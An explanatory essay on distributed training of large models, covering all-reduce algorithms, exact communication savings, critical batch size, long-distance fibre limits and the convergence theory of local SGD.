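# Training algorithms that reduce communication: what they take from optimisation, systems engineering and machine-learning research

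## How many machines train one model, and why the exchange of updates is a problem

Distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many machines at once. In the standard method, the machines exchange their results at every step. Some newer algorithms reduce this exchange, and most of them also change how the model learns, whether slightly or seriously.

The number of machines used to train one model explains the interest in algorithms that reduce communication. According to *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI reportedly used more than 10,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI) for GPT-3. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), which draws on Meta's own experience, reports that the company trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Epoch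 AI, a research institute that tracks computing capacity, put the largest AI data centre of May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, at the equivalent of about 760,000 Nvidia H100 chips, though they need not all be used for a single model. At such scales communication takes a significant part of the training time, and *The Life of a Token* notes that in some configurations it becomes the main bottleneck.

### What training does

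A model is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model does on some examples. For a language model, it is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Training is a search for parameters that make the loss small.

The gradient guides the search. It is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Moving every parameter a short way against its entry therefore lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over all the training data before every move would take far too long, so the training program draws a random sample, the batch, and uses the gradient on that. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the repetition of this one step:

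w ← w − η g

Here w stands for the parameters, g for the gradient on the current batch and η for the learning rate, which sets the step length. "Stochastic" refers to the random draw of the batch, which makes g a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) explains that SGD has played the central role in large-scale machine learning, where more conventional gradient-based techniques typically falter.

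Developers of large models use refinements of this rule. Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running average of recent ones, which reduces noise and speeds up movement in directions on which successive batches agree. Adam adds a running average of the squared gradients and divides the first average by the square root of the second, so that each parameter gets a step size suited to its own gradients. AdamW, the usual version, also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. Muon makes the momentum of a whole weight matrix approximately orthogonal. According to *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), the purpose of this is to learn in rare directions as well as the few dominant ones. *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen, 2026) reports that the most capable models with a publicly known optimiser all use AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and that Muon is the more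 common.

### One step on many machines

In data-parallel training, every worker has its own copy of the model. A worker may be one machine, but for large models it is usually a group of machines. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) puts the memory needed for a 70-billion-parameter model's parameters, gradients and optimiser data at about 1,120 gigabytes, and a typical GPU holds 80. In each training step, every worker computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The workers then average their gradients through an all-reduce, an operation that sums or averages an array over all workers and gives every worker the result. Each worker applies the same update to its copy, so the copies are identical when the next step starts.

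The averaging loses nothing. Suppose N workers take b examples each. Worker k's gradient g_k is the mean of b single-example gradients, and the mean of N such means,

(g_1 + g_2 + … + g_N) / N,

is the mean over all N × b examples, exactly what one enormous machine would have computed. In a small demonstration with four shares, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports agreement to within 1.49 × 10⁻⁸ for every parameter. The remaining difference is rounding, since computers add long lists of numbers slightly differently in a different order. Mehta states what the equivalence depends on: the averaged gradient must count every example of the batch once and with the right weight, and all workers must hold the same parameters when they compute.

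Exchanging updates is slow because the gradients that workers average are large and because messages take time to arrive. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters. At two bytes per entry, the gradient of a 70-billion-parameter model fills 140 gigabytes, and each step produces a new one. Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection carries per second. One of the 800-gigabit network interfaces in OpenAI's newer clusters would need 1.4 seconds to send those 140 gigabytes once, compared with almost 19 minutes for a one-gigabit office connection. The time an all-reduce takes also depends on the number of workers and how they divide the job. Latency is the delay before a message arrives, however short the message, and extra bandwidth does not remove it. On Meta's network, Li and colleagues report 99th-percentile latencies of 40 microseconds within a building and 85 between buildings.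 Between regions more than 200 kilometres apart, latency can reach several milliseconds.

When GPUs train one model in lockstep, they all wait for the slowest. *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) describes training in which a single step involves many millions of data transfers, and one late transfer can leave the rest of the cluster idle.

Two other ways of dividing the work also generate traffic. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations inside each layer across several GPUs, which must then exchange intermediate results layer by layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of GPUs a set of consecutive layers and passes intermediate results from group to group. Large runs combine all of these methods. For its 100,000-GPU runs, Meta kept tensor parallelism inside one zone of a building, where the network is fastest, let pipeline parallelism cross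 zones, and used data parallelism between buildings, because a worker can send the gradients of one layer while it is still computing those of another. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* also uses data parallelism in its plan for a single 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites and 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Developers who want to spread one run over longer distances therefore usually need to reduce the traffic between data-parallel workers.

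### Sending less, and what it does to the update

There are three basic ways to reduce communication or the time lost to it. Workers can communicate less often, each taking a number of local steps on its own copy of the model before they combine the results. In DiLoCo, the best-known method of this kind, synchronising every H steps cuts total traffic by a factor of H (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*). Workers can also send smaller messages, by rounding the numbers coarsely or leaving most of them out. Or they can stop waiting for each other, so that a fast worker carries on with a somewhat outdated model while a slow one catches up. Many systems combine these methods.

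In general, none of the three computes the same update as ordinary data-parallel training. A method is exact if it produces the same sequence of updates as that training, up to rounding, and approximate otherwise. Reordering transfers is exact, and so is sending one layer's gradients while computing another's. Taking local steps is approximate, and an example with a single parameter shows why.

Suppose two workers train a model with one parameter, w. Worker A's data gives the gradient w, worker B's data gives the gradient 3(w − 4), and both start at w = 8 with a learning rate of 0.1. Ordinary training averages the gradients 8 and 12 and moves to 7, then averages again and moves to 6.20. If each worker instead takes two local steps, A ends at 6.48 and B at 5.96, and their models average to 6.22. The small difference arises because the workers computed their second gradients at 7.2 and 6.8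 instead of at the shared value of 7. If they trained until they converged before averaging, the difference would be much larger. A would reach 0 and B would reach 4, giving an average of 2, while the best value for the combined data is 3.

A toy calculation cannot show whether a real model with billions of parameters ends up closer to the harmless case or the harmful one.

### Seconds per step and number of steps

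What a developer cares about in the end is the time until the model is good enough, and that time is a product:

time to a given quality = seconds per step × steps needed

Hardware efficiency is how long each step takes, and statistical efficiency is how many steps are needed. The distinction comes from Zhang and Ré (2014), whose *DimmWitted* studied statistical analysis on a single computer with several processors. Even within one machine, they had to decide how often to synchronise copies of a model. When each processor core had its own copy and exchanged updates only at the end of each pass through the data, the cores ran fast but needed more passes. When the whole machine shared one copy, they needed fewer passes but spent time competing for the same memory. A compromise, with one copy per group of cores, could run more than ten times faster. Mitliagkas, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in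 *Asynchrony begets Momentum, with an Application to Deep Learning*, applied the same distinction to clusters of GPUs. Workers that do not wait for each other finish steps sooner, but they may need more steps because some of their gradients come from older versions of the model.

An exact change doesn't alter the number of steps, so an engineer can measure its effect on training time by comparing the time per step before and after. Li and colleagues could use this measure throughout because they had ruled out every method that alters the update. They say they did this to avoid interfering with the machine-learning team's optimisation and debugging. Based on time per step, they report speed-ups of up to 64.62% over Meta's production configuration.

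When a method only approximates the original computation, timing each step isn't enough to show whether training will finish sooner, because the model may need more steps. Suppose a run needs 100,000 steps of 10 seconds, about eleven and a half days, and a new method cuts each step to 7 seconds. If the model now needs 120,000 steps, the run is 16% shorter, not 30%. If it needs 150,000, the run is longer than before. Telling these cases apart requires training a model with the new method and measuring how good it gets.

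It is also unsafe to train for a short while and extrapolate. Mattson, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, which describes the design of an industry-wide speed test, report that some lower-precision number formats fall behind full precision only after tens of passes through the data, and that some never reach its accuracy. They concluded that a fair test must time the whole run up to a fixed quality. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found that the ranking of optimisers can also flip late in training, as the learning rate falls. The baseline matters too. Some earlier comparisons credited new optimisers with a twofold speed-up over AdamW. When AdamW was carefully tuned, the speed-up from methods like Muon was at most about 1.4 times for models with 0.1 billion parameters and 1.1 times for models with 1.2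 billion.

This is partly true of ordinary data-parallel training too. It is exact for a given batch, but developers who add workers tend to enlarge the batch to keep them all busy, and batch size affects learning. In the results that Mattson and colleagues cite, an image classifier needed about 64 passes through 1.28 million images with a batch of roughly 4,000, and could need more than 80 with a batch of 16,000. That is about 20,000 steps against at least 6,250, so a batch four times as large reduced the number of steps by a factor of about 3.2 at most. *PowerAI DDL* (2017) therefore calls a measure of scaling "vacuous" if it is taken without training to an acceptable accuracy, because a large enough batch can produce any scaling figure.

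### Who knows what

A decision such as exchanging updates every 100 steps instead of every step draws on three kinds of knowledge. Systems engineers use what they know about machines and networks to calculate how many seconds it saves. Optimisation theory, through theorems about iterative methods, can show under which assumptions training still converges and how the error grows with the interval. Machine-learning researchers train models and measure them to learn whether a language model of a given size comes out as good, and with which learning rate. Avesani and colleagues observe that separate research communities study the factors behind training traffic, which makes the combined effect of these factors hard to predict.

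Theoretical results can also differ from practical experience. Do and colleagues prove that, for almost every batch size, Muon fails to converge to the solution of a very simple problem, finding the mean of a skewed set of numbers. A second theorem bounds the error by a constant times (1/M + γ), where M is the batch size and γ the current learning rate, so the error is small when the batch is large and the learning rate is low. Someone who read only the first theorem might well have advised against Muon, which many of the strongest models use. Training runs were needed to show that it works well in practice despite this flaw.

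Some proposals for safer AI would withhold machine-learning knowledge from an AI system but leave it other technical skills. Anyone carrying out such a proposal must decide whether the system may know about distributed training. Much of distributed training looks like ordinary high-performance computing. An all-reduce adds up gradients in the same way as it adds up air pressures in a weather simulation, and an engineer can speed it up without knowing what the numbers are for. Choosing how many local steps a worker may take before its model drifts too far from the others is harder to classify, because the answer depends on how models learn.

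## Working out the communication budget and making the savings that change nothing

Whether a run needs an approximate method depends on how long its machines spend exchanging updates, and on how much of that time ordinary engineering can remove. An engineer can estimate both before training starts.

Suppose, for example, that a developer trains a model with 10 billion parameters at two sites. At 16 bits per number, the model's gradient takes up 160 gigabits. The link between the sites carries 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) each way. Each site has about 75 GPUs, each performing 400 trillion operations per second (400 teraFLOP/s). In every step, a site processes 2 million tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, the figure van Berkel (2026) uses in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*. Each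 site therefore needs 6 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10⁶ = 1.2 × 10¹⁷ operations per step, which its GPUs finish in 4 seconds.

Then the sites exchange gradients, each sending 160 gigabits, which takes 16 seconds. The whole step lasts 20 seconds, and the machines compute for 20% of it. Together the sites process 4 million tokens per step, so a run of 200 billion tokens has 50,000 steps. It takes 11.6 days, compared with 2.3 days if the link were infinitely fast.

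### The ring all-reduce

Two sites can swap gradients directly. With more workers, the amount each one sends depends heavily on how they organise the exchange. If each of M workers sent its whole gradient to all the others, it would send M − 1 copies. The usual alternative for large arrays is the ring all-reduce, which Patarasuk and Yuan analysed in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations*.

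Suppose four workers, numbered 0 to 3, form a ring, and each splits its gradient into four segments. In each of the first three rounds, every worker passes one segment to the next worker, which adds its own values for that segment. Segment 0, for example, starts at worker 1 and passes through workers 2 and 3 to worker 0, which adds the last contribution and then has the complete sum. The other segments start at other workers and are summed in the same way, so after three rounds each worker has one complete segment. In three more rounds, the workers pass the complete segments round the ring until everyone has all four.

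Each worker has now sent six messages of a quarter of the array, or 1.5 times its size. With M workers there are M − 1 rounds in each half, and each message is 1/M of the array:

data sent per worker = 2(M − 1)/M × size of the array

For two workers this is one array, and it stays below two arrays however many workers join. In the example, an exchange would take 24 seconds among four such sites and just under 32 seconds among a hundred.

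Patarasuk and Yuan also proved that no method can send less data than the ring. Each additional worker adds at least two messages for each number in the array, so M workers need at least 2(M − 1) messages per number in total. The proof assumes that the numbers are independent and uncompressed. A developer who wants to send less must therefore change the messages themselves or exchange them less often.

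The ring's weakness is that it needs many consecutive rounds, 2,046 of them with 1,024 workers. A tree, in which sums flow up to one worker and the result flows back down, needs only about 20, but Avesani and colleagues note that links near the top can become bottlenecks. Trees are therefore better for small messages and rings for large ones. On two of the clusters that Patarasuk and Yuan tested, the ring performed better once the array exceeded 256 kilobytes, and the gradient in the example is far larger than that, at 20 gigabytes. Engineers seldom have to write these algorithms themselves. NCCL, a library commonly used on NVIDIA's GPUs, includes a ring all-reduce, which *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) explains step by step.

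### Exact savings and what they gain

The exchange takes 16 seconds only if the communication is sensibly arranged. Suppose all 150 GPUs formed a single ring, each with a full gradient. Every connection in the ring would carry almost twice the gradient, about 318 gigabits. If neighbours in the ring were always at opposite sites, 75 connections would cross the link in each direction, and one exchange would take about 40 minutes. If the ring ran through all the GPUs at one site before moving to the other, only one connection would cross each way, and the exchange would take 32 seconds. Engineers need only a map of the machines to improve the routing in this way. Microsoft lists such mapping as one of three techniques that let it train a 405-billion-parameter Llama model on 8,192 GPUs.

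Hierarchical all-reduce halves the 32 seconds. The GPUs at each site add up their own gradients, then the sites exchange only the totals, and each site distributes the result internally. Li and colleagues tried it on a 17-billion-parameter model. It shortened the training step by 6.83% when the connection between two groups of machines had a sixteenth of full capacity. With a milder bottleneck it made the step slightly slower, because it left the GPUs less memory and they had to work on smaller portions of the batch.

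Overlap shortens a step by running part of the exchange during computing. The backward pass computes gradients from the model's last layer to its first, so the last layers' gradients are ready to send while most of the pass remains. This pass typically takes about twice as long as the forward pass before it, here 2.7 of the 4 seconds. Sending from the start of the backward pass shortens the step to 17.3 seconds. The program can save more time by letting the end of the exchange run into the next forward pass and delivering each layer's numbers just before that layer needs them. The step then takes little more than 16 seconds. With perfect overlap, a step takes as long as the computing or the exchange, whichever is longer, instead of the sum of the two. Overlap can therefore at most halve the step time, and only when computing and exchange take equally long.

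| Arrangement in the example | Time per step | Share spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| One ring, neighbours at opposite sites | about 40 minutes | 0.2% |
| One ring, one site after the other | 36 seconds | 11% |
| Hierarchical all-reduce | 20 seconds | 20% |
| The same, overlapping the backward pass | 17.3 seconds | 23% |
| The same, overlapping the forward pass too | 16 seconds | 25% |

Sending gradients together in larger groups, called buckets, keeps the link full. Li and colleagues point out that throughput cannot exceed the size of a message divided by the latency. NVIDIA measured a round trip of 21 milliseconds between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, which are about 1,000 kilometres apart. At that latency, 8-megabyte messages sent one at a time would use less than a third of a 10 Gbps link, and filling it would take messages of about 26 megabytes. The problem also arises inside a single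 cluster, because the ring cuts each message into as many pieces as there are workers. *Optimizing Network Performance for Distributed DNN Training on GPU Clusters* (2019) warns that in large clusters these pieces can become too small to use the full bandwidth. But with very large buckets, the program has to wait longer before it can send the first one.

Sharding the optimiser's data saves memory without changing the volume of traffic. Halfway through a ring all-reduce, each worker has the finished sum for only one segment of the gradient. It can update just those parameters and then pass round the new parameters instead of the summed gradient, so it needs momentum and other running averages only for its own segment. At Mehta's 16 bytes per parameter, the model in the example needs 160 gigabytes, too much for a typical GPU. Sharding all of this, including parameters and gradients, across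 a site's 75 GPUs leaves about 2 gigabytes on each. However, sharding everything creates extra traffic, because GPUs must fetch parameters before they use them. NVIDIA therefore shards the optimiser's data within each site and keeps a full set at both sites, which keeps this traffic off the long link.

Together these measures can be enough. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 on 3,072 GPUs, half in Chicago and half 1,000 kilometres away in Ashburn, and reached over 96% of the throughput of a single site. Distance on that scale is therefore not an obstacle in itself. Its account does not give the capacity of the link, so we can't tell from this result how much bandwidth such a run needs.

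To make these savings, an engineer needs to know which numbers the program computes, in what order, how large they are and where the machines are, but not how a model learns. Sharding for Muon comes closest to requiring that knowledge, because splitting a weight matrix across GPUs creates traffic whenever Muon needs the whole matrix. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes how a European consortium raised the throughput of a model with almost a trillion parameters from 90 to about 1,300 tokens per second per GPU. One of the main steps was placing the shards in a way that removed most of Muon's communication. The engineers had to know which numbers Muon combines, but not why combining them trains a model well.

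Some speed-ups in systems code change the result, however. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) reports on a 535-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. To keep the traffic regular, each expert accepts a fixed number of token assignments, and the program drops any beyond that number, which came to 3.4% of all assignments. Dropping them slightly changes what the model computes, and only training can show whether that does any harm.

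### Rounding

Even the exact savings can change the last digits of a sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A ring adds up each segment in a different order, and Patarasuk and Yuan warn that this "bracketing" may cause problems, though all workers receive the same result.

Deciding whether such a difference matters takes a little experience with training. *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Foreman, 2026), a lecture from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, describes a routine check there. After every update from the software's outside developers, the team trains for 50 steps and accepts the new version only if the loss, gradient size and memory use exactly match the old values. Anyone can apply that test, but a harmless change in the order of addition could make the new version fail,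 and then somebody has to judge how large a deviation is acceptable.

### A larger batch

With perfect overlap, the machines in the example still stand idle for 12 of every 16 seconds. What determines this is the ratio of computing time to exchange time. For two sites and 16-bit gradients it is

6bW / 16F

where b is the number of tokens per site and step, W the capacity of the link in bits per second and F the number of operations a site performs per second. The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs more computing and more communication in the same proportion. Van Berkel derives a similar rule for whole data centres, in which neither the depth nor the width of the model appears. So the developer can rent a faster link, use fewer GPUs or process more tokens between exchanges.

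Processing more tokens per step seems the easiest choice. With 8 million tokens per site instead of 2 million, the GPUs would compute for 16 seconds, as long as the exchange takes, and would never be idle. The update would still be exact for its batch, but the number of steps may not fall in proportion, as it did not for the image classifier that Mattson and colleagues cite.

Averaging the gradient over more examples reduces its noise, which helps as long as noise is the main problem. Once the estimate is good, further examples add little. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) counts the steps a model needs to reach a fixed loss at a given batch size. Doubling the batch roughly halves the steps up to the critical batch size. Beyond that, the number of steps falls much more slowly, and most of the extra data is wasted.

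In the example, a batch four times as large could cut the 50,000 steps to 12,500, or hardly at all. At 16 seconds per step, the run would take between 2.3 and 9.3 days. If training stays stable, the larger batch adds no time even in the bad case, because the link is so slow that the GPUs would otherwise be idle. But it could use 800 billion tokens when 200 billion would have been enough.

Where the example falls in that range is a question for experiment. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a formula that Zhang and colleagues fitted to measurements:

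critical batch size in tokens = 22.91 × D^0.47

where D is the number of tokens in the whole run. For 200 billion tokens this gives about 4.7 million, so the original batch of 4 million just fits and one of 16 million is far too large. For 10 trillion tokens it gives about 30 million, and the larger batch would be fine. That is a long extrapolation, as the paper applied the formula only up to 152 billion tokens, but it agrees with the "tens of millions" that Li and colleagues give for recent large models.

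The formula doesn't hold everywhere. For a run of 10.4 billion tokens, it gives a critical batch of 1.2 million tokens, but *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), using a different optimisation method, found that batches of 2 million tokens raised the best achievable loss by at most 0.004. The researchers had to try several learning rates at each of four batch sizes, and left other run lengths for later because of the compute required. The critical batch can also depend on how quality is measured. For models that predict what users will do next, *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences* (2026) found a critical batch of about 570 for the loss, but only a third of that for measures of how well the model ranks its top suggestions. Theory is of limited help so far. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* mentions a theoretical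 model that reproduces the main observations, but only for least-squares problems with infinitely wide models.

In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the critical batch size directly and found that it changes during training. By starting with a small batch and enlarging it as the critical size grew, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model to a slightly better loss than in its original run, with 43% fewer steps. That also means 43% fewer exchanges over a slow link, a saving that came entirely from observing how the model learns.

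This makes the larger batch the first borderline case, and supercomputing courses already teach it as standard practice. Foreman's lecture, part of an Argonne course in August 2026, was for people who know high-performance computing but may be new to language models. He covered critical batch size alongside shared file systems, checkpoints (saved copies of a run) and crashed machines, and one of his five closing lessons includes the advice to stay under the critical batch size. He explains that supercomputer users reach this limit early because the large jobs favoured on these machines, of about 2,000 nodes, already exceed it.

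An engineer can follow this advice if somebody else supplies the batch-size limit. Going near the limit takes more work, because a new batch size usually needs a new learning rate. The common rule of raising the rate in proportion to the batch size made one of Argonne's 80-billion-parameter runs break down at step 7 instead of step 29. Foreman recommends tuning again at the intended batch size, which means more training runs.

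### What a long fibre can carry

The remaining option is a better link. Optical engineers plan long-distance fibre with a link budget. They start from the signal-to-noise ratio that the fibre can deliver, then subtract impairments and enough safety margin to keep the link free of errors 99.999% of the time. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, November 2026) asks whether training needs such a reliable link. In Reddy's simulation, four sites train with DiLoCo and send their updates over 1,000 kilometres of fibre.

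On a small task, sending 5 bits per value raised the final loss by about 0.4%, and sending 4 bits raised it by 1.8%. The model could also do without 2% of the exchanges. Sending 5 bits instead of 16 triples the number of values that one wavelength of light carries per second, from 52 to 158 billion. Planning the link for 2% downtime raises that rate by another 6%. Nearly all the gain therefore comes from sending fewer bits per value, and Reddy could find out how few were enough only by training a model.

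The model had only 22,000 parameters, so the result is weak evidence. A language model with 70 million parameters tolerated one bit per value early in training, but the same 1-bit code failed on the small task once training had converged. Reddy estimates that between 1 and 5 bits per value are needed. Whatever the number, some bits must arrive intact. Each group of 32 values shares a scale factor, and an error rate of one in a million on the scale factors was enough to end the language model's run.

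On good fibre, an exact method can be enough. Reddy starts from a wavelength that carries 52 billion values per second, or 832 Gbps at 16 bits each. It would carry the gradient in the example in 0.19 seconds, which would be easy to hide by overlapping the exchange with computing. Even 40 Gbps would do, because the exchange would then take the same 4 seconds as the computing. Exact methods are no longer enough when the link is clearly slower than that threshold, which rises with the number of GPUs. At 2 million tokens per site, one of Reddy's wavelengths could keep up with about 1,560 GPUs at each end.

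The orbital data centres in van Berkel's calculation are far beyond this limit. With 8,000 satellites, 100 Gbps laser links and about a million tokens per step, training a trillion-parameter model would run at a hundredth to a thousandth of its speed on the ground. Faster lasers and new ways of training in parallel would help, but van Berkel sees "no obvious alternatives to all-reduce".

Workers can, however, perform an all-reduce less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers how slow the connections between groups of GPUs would have to be to prevent a training run of Llama's size. If the groups exchanged data at every step, about every 6 seconds, a transfer time of 60 seconds would make training ten times slower. But the report bases its limit on 13.1 megabytes per second, because it allows for methods that send a hundredth of the data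 a hundredth as often.

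## Choosing how often to synchronise

Local SGD is the simplest way to exchange updates less often. In each round, M workers start from the same model, and each takes H ordinary SGD steps on its own data without communicating. The workers then average their models to get the starting point for the next round. After R rounds, each worker has taken T = H × R steps. With H = 1, the method is ordinary data-parallel training, because averaging the models after one step from the same point is equivalent to taking one step with the average gradient. With H = T, the workers average their models only once, at the end of the run.

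The time this saves is easy to work out. In the two-site example, sending models instead of gradients still takes 16 seconds, but each exchange now follows H steps of 4 seconds instead of one. Without any overlap, the machines compute for

4H / (4H + 16) = H / (H + 4)

of the time. If H is 24, 96 seconds of computing come before each exchange, the share is 86%, and the 50,000 steps take 2.7 days instead of 11.6. Raising H to 100 saves another seven hours, and going from 100 to 500 saves less than two. Most of the gain comes from the first few dozen local steps.

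The workers could also use those 96 seconds for one step with a batch of 96 million tokens. That is about twenty times the critical batch size estimated for this run, so most of the computation would be wasted. Local SGD uses the same computation for 24 steps, but the workers' parameters increasingly differ from one another as they take those steps. Much of the theory is about whether many slightly inconsistent steps are better than one precise step.

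### Where the averaged model settles

A smaller-scale version of the earlier example, with two workers and one parameter, shows how the disadvantage of local steps grows with H. Each worker minimises a loss of the form ½a(x − b)², where b is the best value for its own data and a is the curvature, which sets how steeply the loss rises on either side of b. Worker A has a = 1 and b = 0, and worker B has a = 3 and b = 1. The best value for both together is 0.75, the average of 0 and 1 weighted by curvature.

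With a step size of 0.1, every local step multiplies a worker's distance from its own b by 1 − 0.1a. That is 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. After H steps, A has covered a share 1 − 0.9^H of the way to 0, and B has covered 1 − 0.7^H of the way to 1. The averaged model stops moving when the two pulls cancel, at

x = (1 − 0.7^H) / [(1 − 0.9^H) + (1 − 0.7^H)].

| H | Share of the way A covers | Share of the way B covers | Model settles at | Loss above the minimum |
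|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 0.75 | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 51% | 0.73 | 0.2% |
| 5 | 41% | 83% | 0.67 | 3% |
| 10 | 65% | 97% | 0.60 | 12% |
| 24 | 92% | almost 100% | 0.52 | 28% |
| very large | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 33% |

With one local step, B has three times as much influence on the update as A for the same error, which is appropriate because that error raises B's loss three times as much. With many steps, each worker reaches the value that minimises its own loss and stays there. The average then gives both values equal weight, even though errors affect B's loss more. More rounds don't help, because the model has already converged to that average.

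Patel (2025), in *What Makes Local Updates Effective*, derives the same formula for any number of workers and parameters, as long as each loss is quadratic, like these two. The thesis also proves that the bias is at most proportional to the distance between the workers' optima multiplied by the difference between their curvatures, so it disappears if either is zero. Workers with identical data share the same b, so any weighted average of their optima is also b. Workers with different optima but equal curvature all move the same fraction of the way to their optima for any H, so the weights in the average stay correct.

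A smaller step size also reduces the bias. At 0.01 instead of 0.1, ten local steps lead to 0.73, and it takes a hundred to bring the model back to 0.60. The bias depends roughly on the step size times H, which is how far the workers travel between exchanges.

Local steps cause this bias, but they also make fast progress at the start. If both workers begin at 0, the model reaches 0.59 after three exchanges with H = 10, but only 0.37 with H = 1. From the eighth exchange onwards, the model with H = 1 is closer to the true optimum. Khaled, Mishchenko and Richtárik (2019), in *Tighter Theory for Local SGD on Identical and Heterogeneous Data*, saw the same pattern in logistic regression, a simple classification method, when the workers had different data. Where communication was slow, local steps reached a rough solution much faster.

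The bias can also be corrected. At 0.75, A's gradient is 0.75 and B's is −0.75. If A subtracts 0.75 from all its gradients and B adds 0.75 to its own, both workers' local steps lead to 0.75, and the model settles there for every H. *Local SGD* (Gorbunov, Hanzely and Richtárik, 2020) analyses a family of methods with such shifts. No one knows the right shifts in advance, so the workers must estimate them during training. One of the new methods in the paper does this and, in theory, converges to the exact optimum without any assumption that the workers' data are similar. The theory covers convex losses, which have no separate hollows where training could get stuck.

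### How many local steps the theorems permit

Practitioners averaged separately trained models long before anyone had proved that it makes training faster. Stich (2018) noted in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little* that theory had not settled whether M workers using local SGD reach a solution M times as fast as one. He proved that they do if the loss is strongly convex (it curves upwards by at least some minimum amount everywhere) and H, the number of local steps between exchanges, is at most of the order of √(T/(Mb)). Here T is the number of steps in the run and b is the number of examples in each worker's batch. Compared with exchanging at every step, the number of exchanges can therefore fall by a factor that grows with the square root of T.

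His proof tracks the average of the workers' models at every step, even when the workers don't compute it. This average moves by the mean of the workers' gradients, as in ordinary training, except that each worker computes its gradient at a slightly different point. If the workers stay close together, the average behaves almost as it would in an ordinary run, so the main task of the proof is to bound how far apart they can drift in H steps.

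Stich limited the drift by assuming that no gradient is ever larger than some constant. Khaled and colleagues object that a strongly convex loss can't satisfy this assumption unless something confines the parameters, because its gradients keep growing with distance from the optimum. They managed without it. For identical data and a convex loss, they prove that

expected excess loss ≤ 2D²/(ηT) + 2ησ²/M + 4η²Lσ²(H − 1).

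The excess loss is the loss of the model obtained by averaging over the whole run, minus the lowest possible loss. D is the distance from the starting parameters to the best ones, η is the learning rate, T is the number of steps each worker takes, and M is the number of workers. σ² is the variance of the noise in one worker's gradients. L, the smoothness constant, is the largest curvature of the loss. The theorem requires η to be at most 1/(4L).

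The first term is what remains of the initial distance, and it shrinks as the run gets longer. The second comes from gradient noise, which the workers reduce by averaging. Both also appear for ordinary data-parallel training. The third comes from local steps. It is zero when H = 1 and doesn't fall as workers are added, so with many workers it soon becomes the largest. If the workers are to keep their M-fold speed-up, H can be at most about 1 + √T/M^(3/2).

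When workers have identical data, only random noise separates them, so the squared drift grows only in proportion to the number of local steps. Workers with different data drift steadily in different directions, and the last term of the corresponding theorem contains (H − 1)² instead of H − 1. The permitted H is then only about 1 + T^(1/4)/M^(3/4). Khaled and colleagues also mention that federated averaging, a form of local SGD that trains on data held on many devices such as phones, can diverge if the devices take too many local steps.

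For strongly convex losses and identical data, H can be much larger, at about 1 + T/(κM), where the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. The total number of exchanges is then about κM, however long the run.

The interval between synchronisations can vary. Gorbunov and colleagues prove the same convergence rate for a fixed number of local steps and for a random number with the same average.

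### Changing H during a run

Developers normally lower the learning rate η as training proceeds, which allows H to rise. For identical data, the third term of the bound divided by the second is 2ηLM(H − 1), so H − 1 must grow in proportion to 1/η to keep this ratio constant. If a run starts with H = 24 and the learning rate falls to a tenth of its initial value, H can rise to 231 by the end, and the machines in the two-site example then compute 98% of the time. The two-worker calculation gives the same rule, since its bias depends on the step size times H. When the workers have different data and the bound contains (H − 1)², H − 1 can grow only in proportion to 1/√η, so H can rise only to about 74 in the same run.

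Stich reaches a similar recommendation by considering the length of the run. His theorem allows a larger H when the run has more steps, so someone who doesn't know in advance when training will end can begin with frequent exchanges and space them out later. He adds that Zhang and colleagues had observed in experiments that communicating often at the start can bring a model to a given accuracy sooner.

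We can use these rules to adjust H once we know a good starting value, but not to find that value, because the ratio still contains L, which nobody knows for a large model.

### Local steps or one large batch

A proof that local SGD converges doesn't show that it is the best use of R exchanges. The natural rival is large-batch SGD, which computes the same number of gradients between exchanges but computes them all at the shared parameters and takes one step. Leaving out constant factors, its excess loss for convex problems is

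LD²/R + σD/√(MHR).

How the data are divided among the workers doesn't affect this formula, because all the gradients in a round are computed at the same point. The weakness is in the first term, which doesn't contain H because the model is updated only R times, however many gradients the workers compute between exchanges.

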